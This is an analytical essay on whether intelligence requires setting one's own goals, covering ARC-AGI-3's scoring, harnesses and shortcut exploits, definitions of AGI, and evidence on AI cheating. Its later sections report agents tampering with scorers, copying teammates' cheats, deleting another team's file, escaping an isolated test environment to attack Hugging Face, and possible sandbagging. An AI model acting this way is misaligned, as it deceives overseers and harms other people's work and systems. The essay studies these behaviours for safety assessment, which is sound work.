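|---|---|---|
| Active learner | Which version to test | Whoever wanted to find the fault |
| AlphaZero | Moves in its practice games | The developers who had it play to win |
| Robot arm | Which skill to practise | The programmers who told it to maximise progress |
| Agent on the island | Bowling, towers, pictures | Nobody, though its file asked for curiosity |

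If the company scraps the faulty program, there is no reason to test version 512. Choosing that test therefore means choosing a subgoal, and saving more than 1,500 tests is not evidence that a learner needs final goals of its own. Chollet can accept all of this. It is also compatible with the Scientist AI proposal, which leaves room for code outside the Predictor to choose experiments.

The best reply on behalf of goal-setting is that the search for the fault was easy only because someone had already asked a precise question, which nobody has done in open-ended research. When Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing the bacteria on one of his plates, nobody had asked him to look for a medicine in mould. An assistant who cared only about the original experiment would have thrown the plate away. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom similarly argues that software would be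 far more useful if it could "discover new tasks in need of doing".

Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. This definition does not require the system to have goals. Evolution has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years without choosing any of them as a target. So even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, it may not have to set goals.

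Someone told only to discover something important still has to choose a question, and choosing it well takes intelligence. A defender of the separation thesis could also say that this instruction gives research a fixed target, but it is so vague that it leaves almost everything to the researcher. Universities hire professors to discover something important, and it would be odd to conclude that professors never choose their own goals.

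However, the system that answers a question need not be the one that chooses it. A question-answering system could list fifty unexplored questions about mould and rank them by likely importance, using a standard taken from its users, much as a referee ranks grant applications without wanting to do any of the research. A person could then pick a question and ask the system to work on it. Both the ranking and the answer would show intelligence, even though the system would never have adopted a goal of its own.

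Having a person choose each research question would be slow, because the questions change as the work goes on. If a system worked for six minutes and then waited six minutes for the next question, it would be idle half the time. A system that chose its own questions would do twice as much research in a day, and might learn twice as much. But Chollet's formula measures experience in information, not hours, so both systems would get the same score if they learned equally well from the same results.

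## What ARC-AGI-3 tests when it tests goal-setting

In Chollet's first two benchmarks, every solver sees the same few examples, so the benchmarks can't test how well a system chooses its own experience. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, lets players choose their own experience. It is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, and players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test. If that means choosing final targets that no one else has fixed, ARC-AGI-3 measures something that Chollet's definition of intelligence leaves out.

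### How the games work

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. On every turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nothing happens while the player thinks, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows roughly how the game works, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

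Imagine a game that opens with a grey square, a few coloured rings and a blue outline in one corner. The player presses a key and the square moves left. It passes through a blue ring and turns blue. The player suspects that a blue square belongs in the blue outline, steers it there, and the next level appears.

The Foundation divides this kind of play into four abilities. *Exploration* is trying the keys, and *modelling* is working out that rings change the square's colour. *Goal-setting* is deciding that the square should end up in the outline, and *planning and execution* is finding a route and following it.

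Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge. They contain no letters or numbers and don't use cultural conventions such as green for "go". To avoid near-copies, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs. They also had software play at random for up to a million moves to check that luck alone could not win any level after the first.

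The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, ten people per game, and considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the human score of 100 per cent in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

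### Counting moves

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure intelligence "through skill-acquisition efficiency", as Chollet's definition requires. The 2019 formula divides the difficulty of a task by the learner's priors and experience. The restriction to core knowledge is still supposed to control for priors. Unlike earlier versions, ARC-AGI-3 measures experience directly, by counting the moves a player makes in a game it has never seen. Each move can reveal something about the game, so a player that needs fewer moves has learned from less experience.

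The score is called *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE). For each level it is

S = [min(1.15, *h* / *a*)]²

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If people take 20 moves and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 4 per cent, and the testers stop it because it has reached five times the human count. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

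The score for a game is a weighted average of its levels. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game with five levels the weights add up to 15. An AI that completes three levels at human efficiency therefore gets (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent, which is also the most it can get for three levels however fast it is. A less efficient player gets much less for the same three levels:

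| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0% | 0 |

The total is 1.69 out of 15, or about 11 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model that scores 50 per cent on those games is therefore playing about as well as the average person tested at the Foundation's centre, even though the official human score is 100.

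The ARC Prize Foundation uses the number of moves as a stand-in for several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. It is a reasonable measure of data but a poor measure of computation, because a model can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

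Counting moves also combines the moves a player uses to learn how a level works with the moves needed to complete it. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 20 moves. A player who finishes in 30 used 10 to learn how the level works, and a player who finishes in 40 used 20. The slower player needed twice as much exploration but made only a third more moves in total.

### Whose goal is it?

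ARC Prize has described goal-setting in several ways. Before the launch, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* called it "goal acquisition" and explained it as "identifying objectives from context". In the technical report that spring, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that the agent must decide what to target "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". In the summer, ARC Prize said the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". By September, ARC Prize described goal-setting as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards", meaning that a player gets very little feedback.

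Only the spring and summer wordings suggest goal-setting in the strict sense. But the models did not need an intrinsic drive, because the official prompt in the technical report begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The prompt does not specify how to win. In the game with the rings, the player guesses that a blue square belongs in the blue outline. The designer wrote the win condition before anyone played, so that guess is either right or wrong, and finding the win condition is goal inference. A player who would rather arrange the rings in order of size scores nothing for doing so.

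The games also require the player to choose subgoals. The player heads for the blue ring only because the outline is blue, and would ignore the ring if the outline turned red.

The designers still have a reasonable case for the stronger term. Until a player knows the win condition, it has to choose something to aim at without any suggestions. A model that can only carry out explicit instructions would get stuck here, and the designers wanted to expose that weakness. They could add that "win" is almost as vague as the professors' instruction to discover something important.

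But the university has no list of correct questions, so two professors can pursue quite different problems and both do what it hoped for. An ARC-AGI-3 game has a precise win condition that its vague instruction doesn't state, so two players who settle on incompatible win conditions can't both be right.

Exploration comes closer to goal-setting, because a player who pushes a block into a wall just to see what happens may not be thinking about winning at all. But every push counts as a move, so curiosity improves the score only if it helps the player finish in fewer moves. A player who kept experimenting with the block after it stopped being useful would score lower than one who only wanted to win.

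The human testers had an external target too. Nobody explained the games to them, but they received $5 for each one they finished. This makes the comparison between people and models fair, but it means the human results don't measure goal-setting either.

The benchmark does test agency in the weaker sense of Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The controls and rules vary from game to game, so a model can win only by choosing moves based on their effects in that game. A system that does this across dozens of unfamiliar games is clearly pursuing a goal, even if someone else chose it.

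A question-answering system can take ARC-AGI-3, just as it could play Legg and Hutter's playground game, because the official software shows the system the grid, prompts it for the next move and carries out that move. If the system wins, it passes a test of agency by only answering questions.

ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration to what the earlier benchmarks measured and requires the player to pursue a target. ARC Prize now describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The benchmark is therefore compatible with Chollet's view that intelligence doesn't require goals of one's own.

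### From half a per cent to full marks

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. An AI that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 per cent. The models were therefore mostly failing the easy opening levels, or getting through them very slowly.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5 per cent. In July OpenAI reported 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a *provider adapter*, a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI built for its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions only the higher figure.

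The table combines these scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal, who reported the Foundation's end-of-year announcement of 4 December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
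| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra's efficiency surprised the designers, who had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games the systems could win. With the adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize observes that frontier models now tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

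The competition has stricter conditions, requiring entrants to run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score.

The competition's top score on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen won under the team name Fields Model. ARC Prize lists slightly higher scores for the best commercial models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8.

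Some of that progress may come from priors. Before the scores got this high, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. It also pointed out that developers can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles for training, which leaves a model much less to work out during the test.

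Several smaller models do well on static puzzles and very badly on the games. In the same results list, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 and 5.81. A model that can find a rule in examples someone else has chosen evidently can't always find one by acting. These models may explore poorly, or they may just lose track of what they have learned.

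### Memory or agency?

OpenAI's engineers also wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with small puzzles when it could finish a long commercial video game, so they examined its attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages.

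They changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's thinking from one move to the next, and *compaction* summarises old material when the record gets too long, instead of deleting it. With the new settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

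The model, the games and the target stayed the same. If Sol had been failing because it lacked a drive to set goals, saving its earlier reasoning would not have given it that drive.

ARC Prize's tests of Astra on the semi-private games point the same way. They varied how much reasoning the model did at each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
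| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. The most likely explanation is that the extra reasoning partly made up for lost memory by redoing earlier work.

Memory can't explain all of the difference between Astra and Sol, because Astra without the adapter did better on the harder semi-private games than Sol with both settings on the public ones. Astra may also have taken better notes. It invented its own compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. It also recorded which cell controlled which mechanism and wrote unfinished plans as ordered lists of changes.

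ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write, on the grounds that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. Deciding what to write down is a useful ability, so a model that writes poor notes has a weakness. A common harness also makes it easier to compare companies' models, which was ARC Prize's answer to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

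But people in the tests could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next without a notepad. In this respect the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people than the Standard harness does. A more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG doesn't make the comparison fairer, because it let Astra run its own code and human testers had no similar tool. In a maze game with patrolling guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols.

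Someone who thinks intelligence needs agency could reply that memory is part of agency, because pursuing a target over hundreds of moves requires remembering the target and what has already failed. A person who forgot everything once a minute might want many things but could carry out only very short plans. This is a good point about pursuing goals, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence requires setting them, since Sol kept forgetting a plan for winning a game someone else had designed.

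The competition offers more evidence that memory matters. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for research papers with software that keeps everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. During a game, the system learns only through its working context and its own files. It tries a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis, then writes down the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

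Frieder's system has no separately trained policy for exploring, which suggests that a language model can explore well without a built-in preference for novelty if it reasons about gaps in its information and keeps good records. But this is only one system, and Frieder attributes its performance to a combination of many design and training choices. One of the selected submissions for the games also used a model that had been trained further by trial and error, which may have improved how it explored.

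### Winning without understanding

A player can sometimes win one of these games without learning how it works. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, searched all 25 public games for ways to do this. Ten were solvable with one blind action, and five more after a single action to probe the game. Eight others could be solved by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. Of the last two, one could be solved by pressing a particular key repeatedly, and the other by trying varied actions. A fault in the games' software also let a player bypass 18 of the games in one step by sending an empty coordinate.

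Liew's results are hard to reconcile with the Foundation's checks, under which a million random moves should not win any level after the first. Some of the blind wins may have cleared only the first level or exploited the software. In one game, every win by Liew's small test model immediately followed an error message, and Liew says the cause is unconfirmed. Either way, a win on a public game is weak evidence that the player explored intelligently.

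The finding applies only to the public games, and Liew calls the private set the only genuine test. The Foundation doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released software that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The scores for Astra and its successors come from the semi-private games, so Liew's shortcuts don't explain them.

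OpenAI's tripled score comes from the public games, but Sol played the same games with both harnesses. Any shortcuts were available both times, so a general ability to stumble on them would not explain the improvement. Astra's rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games also supports OpenAI's explanation.

The public set is also a poor measure of other harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent. This suggests the models already had most of the abilities they needed, but it doesn't show how well the method works on unfamiliar games. In an earlier test by the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness from Duke University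 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but left it at zero on another.

Training on similar games could inflate even private scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses Witness, a separate collection of interactive puzzles that the researcher Guanghan Ning keeps private. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

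RHAE and Chollet's 2019 formula would score a model differently if it had learned a game's rules before its first move. Under RHAE, the model would get full marks because it used so little experience. Under Chollet's formula, the knowledge it started with would count as priors and lower its score, but testers would need to know what was in the training data to apply the formula. Keeping the games hidden controls for memorised answers but not for long practice at the same kind of game.

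### ARC-AGI-4

When the Foundation launched its third benchmark, it was already working on a fourth and planning a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Faisal reports that the target date for the fourth is the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes its subject as open-ended innovation, which only humans are capable of, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*.

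That last claim is in tension with what AI did in 2026. Faisal's report mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to ARC Prize, AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. It attributes this to goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration, the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. On this view, people are left with the work that comes before there is a precise problem to solve.

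A benchmark for that part might finally test goal-setting, but it would be hard to score. If the designers decide beforehand which inventions count, the player is again inferring someone else's target. If they don't, someone has to judge afterwards whether an idea was new and worthwhile, and counting moves won't help because the task has no fixed end point. The designers could avoid this problem by setting a target that can only be reached with a new idea, as the Riemann hypothesis did for mathematicians for more than 160 years. Such a test would measure invention, but a system with no goals of its own could still pass it.

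## What the dispute changes in evaluating advanced AI

Even if a system with no goals of its own passed a test of invention, people would disagree about whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). This matters because regulations, contracts and investment plans can depend on whether AGI has arrived. Some definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do, while others are also based on how much it does without people. The latter include a position, sometimes unstated, on whether intelligence requires agency.

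### How definitions of AGI treat autonomy

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates autonomy separately from ability and doesn't require a system to be autonomous to count as AGI. Ability levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Morris and colleagues put the leading language models of the time on the lowest level. The autonomy scale describes the system's role when a person works with it. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Morris and colleagues expect systems to reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable.

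In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten broad areas of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory, which they take from a psychological theory. Initiative is not one of the ten. The models they tested did well where knowledge helped and very badly at storing long-term memories.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It adds that such a system must adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate, but it doesn't matter who finds them.

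ARC Prize rejects definitions based on economically valuable work, arguing that they measure skill rather than intelligence. OpenAI's charter uses such a definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further by setting numerical minimums for autonomy. To reach its level for self-improving AI, a system must keep improving in some area for at least seven days in a row.

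*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a way to compare such definitions. It scores each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require ability across very different areas?
3. Does it state whether AGI must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify a standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
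5. Does it keep the same meaning over time?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict and who can change the rules. The third criterion doesn't favour either side of the dispute, because a definition scores high whether it requires goal-setting, rules it out or grades it, provided that it does so clearly.

| Definition | Score on the third criterion | Reason |
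|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most mental tasks | Low | Does not mention autonomy |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Replacing a worker implies some autonomy, but the position is not explicit |
| *Levels of AGI* | High | Grades autonomy on a separate scale |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Partial | Leaves agency out without declaring that answering prompts is enough |
| Chollet's | Partial | Is indifferent to goal-setting, but doesn't declare that answering prompts is enough |

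Chollet's definition also rates high on testability, breadth and its human standard. Its rating for stability is only partial, because ARC-AGI-2 was much harder than ARC-AGI-1 and scores on the two are not comparable. One researcher assigned these ratings, and nobody else has yet applied the criteria to check them.

The partial score for goal-setting is a little harsh on the 2019 paper, in which Chollet says he doesn't model why a system pursues its goal. It is fairer to the ARC Prize Foundation, whose report on ARC-AGI-3 calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy". The Foundation's phrase "any skill a human can" might also require an AGI to learn to decide what is worth doing, since people get better at this with practice.

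### A system that never starts anything

Suppose an AI system can solve any problem people give it, but has to wait for them to notice that something is wrong. If a hospital asked why its patients kept catching the same infection, the system might work for a week, ordering tests and reading records, until it found the cause. It would then do nothing until someone gave it another problem, even if that took a year.

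*Levels of AGI* would place this on-call system at the highest level of AGI and rate its autonomy separately. The system also meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if it can remember earlier cases. It meets the ARC Prize definition if it learns new skills from as little experience as people need, but not if its makers stored all the solutions in advance.

It is less certain whether the on-call system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. The system could do most of the tasks in most jobs, but many jobs include noticing what needs doing. A hospital would not keep a night nurse who answered every question perfectly but never looked in on a patient unprompted. The hospital could, however, tell the system to check every patient each hour and deal with whatever it found. If a standing instruction counts as a problem someone has put to it, the system can do the nurse's job and probably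 meets the charter's definition. Otherwise it may not. Likewise, the system would manage the seven days of continuous improvement only if someone had asked for them.

A developer working towards any of the first three definitions could announce that it had built AGI and leave the on-call system as it was, but one working towards the charter's definition might have to make the system start tasks on its own. The choice of definition can therefore lead a company to add the feature that worries people most about advanced AI.

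A regulator would face a similar choice. Suppose a law imposes extra duties on anyone who runs an AGI. If the law follows *Levels of AGI*, it covers the on-call system, which is sensible if the danger is that someone will ask for a weapon. If the law applies only to autonomous systems, it may miss that danger completely. The word "autonomous" is also no clearer than "AGI". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes an international standard under which an autonomous system can change its intended use or goal without outside intervention, which the on-call system can't do. But the document itself defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision, and a week of unsupervised detective work in a hospital meets that definition.

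In practice, a buyer needs to know how much of the work its own staff would have to do, and can't learn this from any of the first three definitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) explains why with the example of an agent whose model, tools and request are fixed. Its developers can still make it more or less autonomous by changing how much they involve the user. Under the company framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's ability informs but doesn't determine how much autonomy the company allows it. A buyer following this approach could give the on-call system the top rating for ability and still require a person to approve everything it did.

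### What ability says about inclination

If the separation thesis is right, a high ability score is weak evidence of what a system will pursue. Safety assessors would need a separate test of inclination, meaning what a system tends to do when it could do something else. Many autonomy ratings would not serve this purpose because, according to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such ratings would show that the on-call system could do a lot unattended, but not what it would be inclined to do.

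If the practical version of the entanglement thesis is right, rising ability is a warning sign. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI far beyond human ability is very likely to behave in goal-oriented ways, and very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

The two views lead to different conclusions when a system passes a test for dangerous goals. Suppose the test detects 80 per cent of systems that have such goals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. If ability makes no difference and 10 in every 100 systems have dangerous goals, then 2 dangerous systems and about 86 harmless ones pass, so a system that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If instead 60 in every 100 highly capable systems have dangerous goals, then 12 dangerous systems and 38 harmless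 ones pass, and the chance is 24 per cent. An assessor who accepts the practical entanglement thesis should therefore demand a much better test for dangerous goals as ability rises.

So whether ability and inclination go together in real systems matters a great deal. The best evidence so far is about cheating.

### Cheating rates

In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

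| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, cheated least of the models in the table, which suggests that ability alone does not make models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the older Opus 5, although the margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5).

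The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked directly for a connection between capability and attempts to cheat. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must follow set rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden sequence of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that across developers the more capable models didn't try more often. AISI concludes that training methods, including those meant to make models behave well, substantially affect cheating.

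This is good evidence that ability and one kind of inclination can vary independently, but weaker evidence about what would happen without the developers' efforts. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their best models hardest against cheating, which could hide a tendency for more able models to cheat more. A strong model also has less need to cheat, because it can often do the task properly. It may also be better at cheating without getting caught, which is why AISI describes its figures as lower limits.

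A model also has no single, fixed rate of cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Watching a teammate doesn't make a model much more capable, so the agents' inclination to cheat had changed while their ability stayed about the same. An assessor who tests a model only on its own may badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

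However, an agent that cheats on an assigned task is not choosing a final goal. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent chose a bad subgoal, but it would presumably have had no reason to touch the file if it hadn't been asked to free up space. The on-call system could cheat in the same way without ever starting anything on its own, and a system that never cheated on its assignments might still start a project nobody had asked for when it had no assignment.

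Cheating could still be a sign that a system has picked up a goal of its own. A model that cheats at every kind of task might have the general goal of scoring highly, whatever its users want. Vaid found that cheating carried over to some extent. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But the first group may only have learned that the people in charge accept cheating. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This is a reason to take cheating seriously as a warning sign, although misbehaviour is not the same as goal-setting.

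Harm doesn't require goal-setting either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They were trying to do well on a test that people had given them.

### When safety rests on limited ability

An assessor doesn't need to know a system's goals if the system can't do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument. It makes one claim about ability, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others about whether the models have harmful inclinations.

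METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed these claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out harmful inclinations in the models. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

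The review is therefore evidence about risk, but it provides little evidence about goals. It is compatible with models that have no goals of their own and with models that have bad goals they can't yet act on. This difference affects safety only as ability grows, because models without goals stay safe while those with bad goals become able to act on them.

AI models are becoming more capable. In a 2025 review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR cited limited capabilities as one reason to consider the risk of sabotage low. By November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, although METR still judged the catastrophic risk low. Such a threshold treats ability as a warning, as supporters of the practical entanglement thesis recommend.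 Supporters of the separation thesis can accept it too, because a more capable system does more damage if its inclinations are bad, even if that rarely happens.

Once assessors can no longer rely on an AI's limited ability as a reason to think it safe, they will need direct evidence of what it is inclined to do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

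Ability and inclination are also hard to measure separately, even if they are distinct. A model that cheats on an ability test scores too high, and AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model deliberately did badly, it would score too low, and an assessor might conclude that it was too weak to be dangerous. So an assessor can trust an ability score only if they already know something about the model's inclinations.

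### What a test of goal-setting would need

None of this evidence shows whether any system sets its own goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) comes closer with a scale of scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses its own experiments to answer a question people have set. At level 4, it also thinks up smaller questions within a field people have chosen. At level 5, it identifies important scientific problems for itself. The scale describes how much people intervene and, according to the paper, doesn't by itself measure intelligence. Even a level 5 system may not set its own goals, because a laboratory could have assigned it the search for problems.

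A proper test of goal-setting would have to begin without a task, and doing nothing would have to be an acceptable response. Suppose a model spends a month in a simulated workshop with tools and materials but no instructions, and it keeps building clocks. Goal-setting is only one of several possible explanations, and the examiner could check for the others by changing the workshop.

| Change | Result that counts against goal-setting | Explanation it would support |
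|---|---|---|
| Reword the opening message | Clocks appear only when the message mentions craft or curiosity | The message supplied the goal |
| Hang a working clock on the wall | The model stops building clocks | It wanted to know the time for some other purpose |
| Make the gears the wrong size | It goes on assembling gears that don't turn | Building clocks is a habit |
| Interrupt with a request for help | It never returns to the clocks | It was filling time |

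Suppose a model built clocks whatever the message said, switched to sundials when the gears didn't fit, and resumed work after every interruption. It would be hard to describe this behavior without saying that the model wanted to make clocks, but people could still disagree about whether it had chosen that goal or training had fixed it. The examiner could learn more by running many copies. If every copy built clocks, training probably left little room for choice. If one built clocks, another bred simulated beetles and a third wrote a history of the workshop, each copy's goal would depend more on what happened during its month, though some of the variety might be chance.

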